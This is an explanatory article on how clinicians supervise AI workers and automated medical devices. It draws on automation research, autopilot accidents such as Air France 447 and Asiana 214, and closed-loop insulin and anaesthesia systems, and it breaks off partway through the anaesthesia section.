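# Professionals as supervisors of AI workers: oversight, override and explanation

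## What does it mean to supervise an AI worker?

In most clinics a doctor decides every prescription renewal. When a patient requests more blood-pressure tablets, the doctor checks the chart and then renews the drug, refuses, or asks the patient to come in first. Suppose the clinic gives these decisions to an AI system, as Utah has allowed in a pilot. The system reads the chart, applies the clinic's rules and sends the renewal to the pharmacy. The doctor may never see the request, but she is still responsible for what the system does with it.

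A system like this, which carries out a task over many steps and makes decisions along the way, is an AI worker. The doctor is its supervisor, the professional who is accountable for its output but doesn't make each decision. Part of this change is already ordinary practice. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", who accepts, rejects or revises what a machine has drafted. The doctors and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected the change to go further. Unprompted, they distinguished tools they consult from systems they would delegate part of a workflow to. One nurse thought such a system would take away a lot of organisational work, but still wanted to know what it had done.

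### Three forms of oversight

Supervisors differ mainly in when they see a decision. Picture a clinic that receives a hundred renewal requests a day.

Under **approval of each case**, often called "human in the loop", nothing the AI worker proposes takes effect until a person authorises it. The doctor opens a queue of a hundred drafted renewals, each with the relevant test results beside it, and signs most and corrects some. She types and looks up less than she used to, but she makes as many decisions.

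Under **supervision by exception**, or "human on the loop", the AI worker acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. It may act alone only within its operating limits, which are stated conditions such as a drug on an approved list, an unchanged dose and a recent blood test. It passes every other case to the doctor, which is called escalation. If eighty of the hundred requests fall within the limits, she handles the twenty hard ones and monitors the other eighty, any of which she can override, meaning stop, change or reverse. She no longer has easy cases to break up the hard ones, and watching eighty sound renewals is dull.

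In an **audit**, the doctor reviews all of the decisions, or a sample, after they have taken effect. She might read thirty of last week's renewals, looking for mistakes and above all for a pattern among them. If she finds a mistake, she can phone the patient and tighten the limits, but the patient already has the tablets.

Proposals for real services usually mix these forms. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and five colleagues, 2025) divides the work by patient, with the AI handling a defined subset of cases alone and supporting the clinician on the rest. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, divides it by action. Some actions, such as following laboratory values or spotting a missing test, run automatically. Others wait for a clinician to confirm them, and some must be handed to a clinician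 entirely.

Writers use the "loop" phrases inconsistently, so the phrases are an unreliable guide to the kind of supervision involved. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide to hospital governance, uses "on the loop" for reading logs afterwards, which is audit. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, uses it for an AI that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, which sounds closer to approval of each case. A safer test is whether a person can still stop the decision before it affects the patient.

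### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The idea of supervising a machine is older than modern AI and comes from research on remote-controlled machines in space and under the sea. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance, particularly their arms and sensors. Direct control was hard because the water was murky, the arms were clumsy and signals arrived late, but a computer could take over short stretches of the work. With one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator could teach the computer to take a nut off a bolt. The arm would grip the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and repeat these steps if it still met resistance. The operator pressed a button to start the routine, watched, and could end the computer's control by pulling the control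 stick or pressing stop.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as what a person does to start, monitor and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, later divided the job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. In the renewal clinic, planning means choosing which drugs the system may handle, and programming means turning that choice into operating limits. Monitoring means watching for problems, such as a renewal that went out on a two-year-old kidney test. Diagnosing means finding out what went wrong, intervening means overriding the system, and learning means rewriting the limits to prevent a repeat. Much of this work happens before the system runs or after it has gone wrong, and little of it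 resembles deciding whether to approve a renewal. Sheridan compared the study of supervisory control to the study of management. He also listed ways in which automation can alienate people from their work, including an erratic mental workload, misplaced trust and the abandonment of responsibility.

The best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels, also comes from Sheridan and Verplank's report. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it, and at level 7 it does the whole job and then has to report what it did. At level 10 the computer determines whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Levels 5, 6 and 7 correspond roughly to approval, supervision by exception and audit.

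A single number for how automated a job is doesn't show which part the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these a little or a lot. A renewal service might collect every chart unaided and still leave the choice to the doctor. The paper also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is important for supervisors. A doctor who stops deciding renewals takes on a different job, and may not be good at it even if she was good at deciding them.

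### The A0 to A4 scale

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, adapt this kind of thinking to clinical AI. They assign a level to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, rather than to a product, so the same software could be at A1 for dose changes and at A3 for plain renewals. The level depends on who holds the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the individual case. Other features help describe the arrangement: how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the system's actions reach, and whether its scope can adapt.

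Applied to prescription renewal, the scale runs like this:

| Level | What happens to a renewal request | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The system displays the dose, the last refill date and the latest kidney test | Decides, and writes the order |
| A1, advisory decision support | The system recommends a 90-day renewal and gives its grounds | Weighs the advice, and writes the order |
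| A2, human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the complete order and holds it | Checks this patient's order and releases it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The system sends the order to the pharmacy if the case falls inside the operating limits, and escalates it if not | Sets the limits, takes the escalated cases, overrides, audits |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The system follows the patient's blood pressure for months, ordering tests and changing the dose or drug as results arrive | Oversees the treatment as a whole |

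At A1 the doctor must still write the order herself, and she tends to do some thinking as she writes. At A2 she can release a ready-to-run order with one click, which is why Liu and Liu require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a clinic permanently. For clinics that do delegate, they propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" supports that authority with evidence from the place where the system runs and states the remaining risks. If the conditions are not met, the clinic should withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it. The scheme is still a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different assessors would give the same system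 the same level and of how the scheme would affect care.

### Why the step from A2 to A3 matters most

At A2 the doctor authorises one patient's renewal, while at A3 she authorises a rule that also covers patients she has never thought about.

Suppose a limit lets the AI worker renew a prescription whenever the patient's last blood test is less than a year old. One patient had a normal test in the spring but last week started a second drug that strains the kidneys. A doctor who opens the chart might notice. If the limits don't cover the new drug, the AI worker renews the prescription, and it does the same for every patient in that position until someone finds the gap. At A2 a bad order has to get past two checks of different kinds, while at A3 it has to get past only one, and the human check comes later or not at all. Rules do have the advantage of applying the same way all day, whereas a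 doctor becomes less consistent when tired. But the supervisor now has to judge whole classes of cases in advance instead of judging each case as it comes up.

Other writers draw the line in the same place. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, notes that drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve involves a different level of agency from placing an order autonomously. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* numbers its levels differently, from L0 to L5, but also places the critical transition where advice becomes delegated execution. Lawmakers may follow. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law that Utah officials posted in November 2026 separates "assistive" systems, which take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision",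 from "directive" ones, which act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action. A third class diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no meaningful review. This agreement lends the distinction some support, but it comes from people reasoning about the same problem, and none of these frameworks rests on a count of patients harmed on either side of the line.

The line is arguably less sharp in a clinic than on paper. A doctor who signs a hundred drafted renewals in ten minutes is officially working at A2 but in practice at something like A3. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes this more likely. AHRQ notes that the model assumes human reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. To address this, the Utah draft counts review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has judged "the specific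 output for the specific individual" before the patient receives anything. Whether a service is at A2 therefore depends on what the doctor actually does, which can't be determined from the software's settings.

The step also changes the experience of being responsible. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they deal with daily. Some systems supported the workers' decisions, some made consequential decisions that the workers then had to explain to the people affected, and some directed the workers themselves. Lee calls the problem that can result "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which authority over an outcome moves to the AI while responsibility for it stays with the worker. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but it closely matches the supervisor's position at A3, where she answers for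 a renewal she did not authorise.

### Why organisations want the change

Clinicians themselves cite workload as the motive for delegating to AI. Zhai calls the attention they lose to fragmented software and repetitive digital tasks "digital servitude", and proposes relieving it with an "AI resident", named after the junior doctor who prepares work for a senior one. Zhai keeps delegation narrow and deliberately adds friction at high-risk moments.

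The time that checking takes pushes organisations further than that. If a proper check takes two minutes, a hundred renewals a day take the doctor more than three hours, however fast the AI worker drafts them. The clinic can reduce that time only if she checks less carefully or stops checking some cases. Jia and colleagues argue for leaving some cases unchecked, chosen by stated criteria, and expect this to cut review time. AHRQ warns that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce workload, and that clinicians may get this benefit by reviewing less carefully.

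Waiting for a professional's signature slows work and limits access to care. A prescription renewal that needs no signature can go out on a Sunday night, and a patient with no doctor nearby can get it without waiting for an appointment. Some administrative work already runs this way. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents that send insurers requests for advance approval of treatment without anyone triggering them, and inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients. But the delay that organisations want to remove also gives someone time to catch a mistake. The same guide warns that failures in such systems come faster, are harder to trace and are more likely to spread before anyone notices.

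### Is an AI worker a member of the team?

Much of the research on these arrangements goes under the name "human–AI teaming", which is a disputed term. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, argues that people should view AI as "a genuine teammate" rather than a tool. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of definitions, cites a prominent one from O'Neill and colleagues, under which humans and an AI are a team only if the humans recognise the AI as a member with a distinct role. By that strict definition the term does not fit, because the 2026 review itself reports that people often begin by thinking of AI as a tool, although their expectations can widen with prompting.

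People differ in how far they see an AI worker as a subordinate. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), researchers placed an AI agent in working teams. One participant called it a "failing apprentice", another called it a "talkative intern", and a third likened it to a new hire. Others wanted more from it. One did not want it to be "really deferential", and another was glad when it messaged the team to correct work that had drifted from the plan. An experiment in *The New Social Image* (2026) suggests that these judgements depend on how competent and proactive the AI is. Participants rated a less competent AI more as a subordinate and a more proactive one more as a superior. They saw it most clearly as a teammate when it was competent but held back.

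The vocabulary of human teams also fits AI workers badly. Participants in *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* tried to apply statements about team quality to AI members and had trouble with those about effort, rewards and recognition. One said that "non-humans lack intrinsic motivation toward team success".

The word "team" can reasonably be defended. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* uses it for a process of working together, says that this implies no human-like agency, and asks for clear lines of authority between people and machines. The framing may also have practical value. One study in Kargarnovin and colleagues' review found that people whose training presented the AI as a teammate performed better in the long run than those whose training presented it as a tool. Another found, however, that adding an AI teammate could leave a group worse off than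 an all-human group.

For the renewal clinic, "supervisor" is still the more accurate word, because colleagues can share responsibility for a bad decision, but the AI worker has no licence that could be revoked. The label probably matters less than whether everyone knows who decides what. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that when people are unsure whether an AI is advising, executing or sharing responsibility, they spend their time working out its role instead of doing the task.

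## What did aviation learn from supervising autopilots?

For most of a long flight, a machine makes the moment-to-moment decisions while the airline pilots watch it and remain responsible for the result, as the doctor does in the renewal clinic.

An autopilot steers the aircraft to hold a heading, a height or a rate of climb that the pilots have set. An autothrottle (autothrust on an Airbus) adjusts engine power, usually to hold a speed. Both have modes that determine what they control. In one mode, for example, an autothrottle leaves the speed to the pilot.

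When the autopilot is on, the pilots choose its modes, monitor the aircraft, cross-check each other, and take over by hand if something goes wrong. One of them, called the pilot flying, handles the controls or instructs the autopilot, while the other, called the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments, the flight path and the pilot flying.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why supervising automation is hard. It deals mainly with control rooms in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers think people are unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The main ones are usually watching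 the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and correct. After years of watching a machine do this, experienced operators may perform like novices. They also take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

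Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to understand what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to develop this understanding. An operator who has to take over in a hurry acts without it.

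Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write numbers down without taking them in.

A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check them. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

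Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is a short argument based on other people's experiments, and it doesn't oppose automation. One study she cites found that an autopilot improved control in a busy cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand on a single simple task. In another, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She also warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously."

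### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the autopilot on and the captain resting outside the cockpit. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, uses data from the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

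The engines and controls still worked. The crew had lost reliable speed readings for about a minute at most, and neither copilot called for the procedure that covered this. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, until it stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling fast. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

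The BEA can only infer what the pilots believed. The pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The messages on his screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and he may have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of excess speed. He may also have relied on the common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only while the protections it had now lost were working. At times the flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the display, indicated that he should raise the nose. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when he correctly lowered the nose.

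Supervision broke down at several points. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed only the consequences, in a quick series of messages. The pilot monitoring read these out when he needed to be watching the climb, and he could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick. When he took control, the other pilot took it back almost at once without a word. When the captain came back, he did not understand the situation, much as Bainbridge had described.

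The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that those crews, like the Air France pilots, had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Nearly all of the earlier crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Neither Air France copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. The aircraft's safety case assumed that a surprised crew would steady the plane and quickly diagnose the fault, but the BEA concluded that training and cockpit design did not reliably produce that behaviour.

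### Asiana 214

Four years later, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists three deaths among the 291 passengers, though some later accounts list four.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash, records that the pilot flying had not called out his earlier change of autopilot mode.

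Asiana's rules required a stable approach at 500 feet, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute rather than the appropriate 700 or so. The crew should have abandoned the landing. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

Cox, who investigated the crash for the NTSB, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation "worked exactly as designed". All three pilots told investigators they thought the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the approach speed. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain learning to fly the 777 under an instructor. The instructor was therefore supervising both the trainee and the automation, and the NTSB found his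 supervision of the trainee inadequate.

Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but it also blamed the design. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the airline argued the autothrottle should have kept the speed up even in HOLD, and that regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB put the crew's errors first, and listed as contributing factors the system's complexity and the poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

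Supervision failed differently in the two crashes. On the Air France flight, it was obvious that the automation had stopped, but the crew could not tell why. On the Asiana flight, the automation stopped controlling one thing, the speed, and the crew kept trusting it. Bainbridge's advice to make failures obvious would have only partly helped the Air France crew, who also needed to know the reason. Strictly speaking, it would not have applied to the Asiana flight, because no component had failed.

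### The rules pilots work under

Aviation's remedies predate these crashes in part, and investigators have pressed for more of them since.

Some rules restrict when the machine may act. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, gives this as an example of a clear boundary. The renewal clinic's operating limits follow the same idea, but in aviation the limits come with the certified system.

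Other practices keep the crew's attention on the machine. A pilot who changes a mode is supposed to say so, which gives the other pilot a chance to catch a mistake. After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB (2014) told Asiana to reinforce its standard procedures for operating the automatic controls. Ong and colleagues describe pilots regularly recording their altitude, fuel and time to destination and comparing them with the flight plan. The comparison probably matters more than the writing, since Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

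Pilots also have what Ong and colleagues call a "golden rule" that they must understand what the automation is doing at all times. If they lose track, they reduce it step by step, or switch it off, and fly by hand until they understand the situation. It is a good rule, but it depends on pilots knowing that they are confused, and the Asiana crew wrongly thought they understood the autothrottle. It also depends on pilots being able to fly by hand, which the Air France 447 crew couldn't do after the automation had disconnected.

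That makes training especially important. European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years, according to Ong and colleagues, and after its crash Asiana promised more simulator landings without automated guidance, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014). But pilots in a simulator usually know roughly which failure is coming, as the BEA report explains. The Air France copilots had each practised losing their speed readings, but without the shock or the many messages they later faced. The BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

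Finally, someone must have final authority, which is of little use in an emergency if the people present haven't settled who holds it. The captain is the pilot-in-command and stays responsible whether or not the autopilot is flying. On Air France 447, the captain went to rest without formally naming his deputy. The less experienced copilot was implicitly in charge, but after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot began to lead without anyone saying so.

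These remedies can also cause problems. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. For example, the BEA report lists too many procedures, or overly detailed ones, among the reasons pilots may be unprepared for the unexpected.

### Can one pilot do the job?

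Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, a rare direct test of what a second supervisor contributes. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on two simulator experiments, a survey, interviews and earlier research.

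The researchers worried most consistently about losing cross-checking, which they call one of the cornerstones of flying with a crew. In one experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake was discovered only when the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers thought current technology could not check every decision. That would leave the pilot to check his own decisions, with an obvious risk of repeating his mistakes.

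A sleeping colleague is also a poor backup. Grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking, and people judge their own recovery badly. Crews in the simulator said it was hard to work as a team again after one of them had been away. The pilots left alone reported being bored throughout. A pilot left alone might also fall ill. In one simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and the researchers judged existing sensors less reliable than a person at detecting it.

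Not every result went against the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just returned from a rest, although the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The sample was small, and the manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to build.

EASA concluded that with current cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025). That is weaker than finding that one pilot is unsafe, but it was enough to stop the change because EASA expects those who want to remove a pilot to show that safety would not suffer. The agency had already moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). It has since called fully single-pilot operations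 "not foreseeable in the next decade" (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*). A clinic that moves a task from A2 to A3 also removes a check by a second party and could reasonably face the same burden of proof.

### Autopilot or copilot?

Ong and colleagues think medicine should learn from aviation's experience, but they prefer the term "digital copilot" to "autopilot", which suggests a machine that replaces the doctor. They argue that very few medical algorithms work entirely alone, and that "autonomous" and "decision support" are points on a continuum. The doctor would remain pilot-in-command, while the AI contributed speed and consistency. They want clinicians to rehearse cases in which the AI fails, to learn when to trust it and when to override it. They also raise the possibility of setting a minimum amount of practice without AI.

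The word "copilot" fits a system that advises a doctor or drafts an order for her to sign. It fits the A3 renewal service less well, because the doctor may never see most of the cases and nobody works alongside the system. "Autopilot" seems more accurate there, and it reminds people that somebody must supervise the system. "Copilot" may also overstate what the system can do, since a human copilot is a qualified pilot who can question the captain's decision and land the aircraft without him.

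Lazarus (2026), a psychiatrist, rejects the autopilot comparison in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*. He was answering a doctor whose plane had landed itself in fog and who wondered whether AI would one day handle the trickiest diagnoses. Lazarus replies that automatic landing, which by his figure accounts for less than 1 percent of landings, is a narrow task with a fixed runway and predictable physics, whereas in medicine the goal itself may be in dispute. He adds that it may be unclear who is responsible when an AI misses a cancer, as it is not with an automatic landing.

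His point about the narrow task is sound. His point about accountability is weaker, because Asiana and the investigators disagreed over how much of the crash to blame on the autothrottle's design. He also calls autopilot "abdication", although he describes pilots overseeing an automatic landing before, during and after it. He ends by admiring a pilot who knows when to question the instruments and stays responsible while the machine flies, but that pilot is a good supervisor of an autopilot.

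The comparison with medicine has limits, however. Aircraft of one type are built alike and passengers have no say in how the crew lands, whereas two patients on the same blood-pressure tablets may have very different kidneys, and one of them may want to stop taking the tablets. These differences matter less for a narrow task, such as renewing a prescription unchanged, than for diagnosing a patient or choosing between treatments. Some medical tasks are even more like flying. Ong and colleagues compare the golden rule to automated anaesthesia, where the clinician has to know the system's limits and switch to manual control if the patient drifts outside them.

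Language models are harder to supervise than earlier aviation automation, which engineers designed with explicit failure modes and standard alerts. A language model can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one, and its stated reasons may not reflect valid reasoning. Ong and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build language models that signal uncertainty and stay within defined limits. A clinic's operating limits determine which cases a model may handle, but they don't alert staff when it misreads the chart in a permitted case.

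An airliner has at least two pilots, who follow the same flight for hours. The renewal clinic has one doctor for eighty automatic decisions a day, each about a different patient, and she can't keep them all in mind. A pilot sees the aircraft respond within seconds, while the effects of a bad renewal may take weeks to appear. Bainbridge's control room is a better model for the clinic than the cockpit in this respect, because its operator watched over many control loops and, without alarms, couldn't quickly find the part that was going wrong. Bainbridge also distinguished processes that can be shut down from those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Here the clinic is better off than the crew, because it can often stop the AI worker and hold the requests until a doctor has looked at them, provided that no patient runs out of tablets in the meantime.

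## Which medical machines already act by themselves?

Some medical machines were making moment-to-moment decisions well before language models existed. An insulin pump can change its wearer's dose every few minutes, and a camera system in a family doctor's office can refer a patient to an eye specialist before any doctor has looked at the photographs.

### Automated insulin delivery

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. Then it measures again, so the next adjustment can make up for an error in the last one. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed loop.

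Automated insulin delivery systems for diabetes connect a wearable glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program that adjusts the dose. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, because their bodies make none. Too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can lower glucose enough to make a person pass out.

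Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, describe the rules of one such program, which their university developed and the US company Tandem Diabetes Care sells. Every five minutes Control-IQ acts on a forecast of the glucose level half an hour ahead, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

| Forecast glucose | What the pump does |
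|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the patient's programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The correction is only 60 percent of the dose the program calculates. If the pump loses the sensor signal for 20 minutes, it returns to the patient's programmed rates until the signal comes back. This gives the patient some time to find out what is wrong, whereas pilots have to take over as soon as an autopilot disconnects.

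*Tandem T:Slim X2*, a patient guide from Cambridge University Hospitals, lists what the patient and the diabetes team can set, including the background rates, the insulin needed for a given amount of carbohydrate, and the patient's weight. The patient also has to count the carbohydrate in each meal and give a dose for it, usually 10 to 15 minutes before eating, because the loop responds too slowly to food. On the A0 to A4 scale, the pump is at roughly A3 for background insulin and A2 for meals.

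Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ Alerts on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* describes three alarms. The first sounds when glucose is above 200 and is not forecast to fall despite extra insulin. The second sounds when low glucose is forecast. The third sounds when the pump has stayed at its two-hour maximum of insulin for 20 minutes, and the pump then pauses delivery. Each alarm repeats every five minutes until the user clears it.

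The patient should take over when some problems occur. CUH advises that if glucose stays high for more than two hours despite corrections, the tube under the skin has probably failed and needs changing. If an illness raises ketones (the acids that cause ketoacidosis) above a stated level, the patient should switch off the automation, because it can't increase insulin fast enough.

CUH also warns against overriding the system by entering imaginary carbohydrates to get more insulin. Patients used to do this with pumps, but in a closed loop it raises the risk of low blood sugar. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, notes that the manufacturer recommends switching to a profile with stronger settings instead, which changes the program's rules without giving it false information.

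The patient or a parent therefore supervises this machine from minute to minute. The professionals train the patient, help choose the settings and audit the uploaded data afterwards.

### How well the insulin loop works

In the main trial, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 patients to a closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor without the automation. The closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the control group's stayed at 59. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points amounts to more than two and a half hours a day. Time with glucose too low also fell slightly. Neither group had a serious low, but one patient on the closed loop developed ketoacidosis. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ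 technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a similar gain of about 12 percentage points.

The benefit seems to extend to type 2 diabetes. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), funded by Tandem, followed 319 adults for 13 weeks and found a 14-point difference in time in range in favor of automated delivery. The control group kept its previous way of taking insulin, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of automation from that of getting a pump.

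People also keep the loop switched on. Breton and Kovatchev found that the program was in control for a median of 94 percent of the time among 9,451 users who had worn Control-IQ for a year. These users were early adopters, nearly all of whom already used a pump that could suspend insulin by itself, and the study had no control group. Breton and Kovatchev also cite a clinic where 92 children and young adults started on another system. Within six months, 30 percent of them had stopped using its automatic mode.

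Recalls show how such machines fail. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that some Tandem Mobi pumps were falsely detecting blockages. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it, and Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and these did, but a patient can sleep through an alarm. Stopping is also unsafe for someone who needs insulin all the time.

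Other faults were harder to notice. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* covers certain pods for Omnipod 5, a rival system. Webull, an investment site, reported that the pods could leak insulin without triggering a warning, even in automated mode. The glucose sensor still read correctly, so a patient could see the level rising, but any extra insulin the program ordered might leak out too. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* concerns a software defect that could cause Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's program, to give an unexpected correction dose.

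Developers are now trying to remove the patient's remaining tasks. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them, so asking them to announce meals introduces errors. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a system that needs no announcements, in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 53 percent of the time with their glucose in the target range, against 38 percent with conventional treatment. The only severe episode of low blood sugar in the closed-loop period came when the program was not running. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports promising early results from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes who tried a new program with and without announcing meals. Products on the market still mostly depend on announcements. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes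 a new consensus framework that sets out what a system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop.

### Anaesthesia and blood pressure

In closed-loop anaesthesia, a monitor converts the electrical activity of the patient's brain into a number from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). The anaesthetist sets a target, commonly between 40 and 60, and the controller raises or lowers the flow of an anaesthetic such as propofol to stay near it. The anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing, circulation and movement, the progress of the operation and the quality of the brain signal. Electrical surgical tools can distort that signal, causing the controller to base the dose on a false reading. Signal distortion, heavy bleeding and patient movement are all reasons for the anaesthetist to take over.

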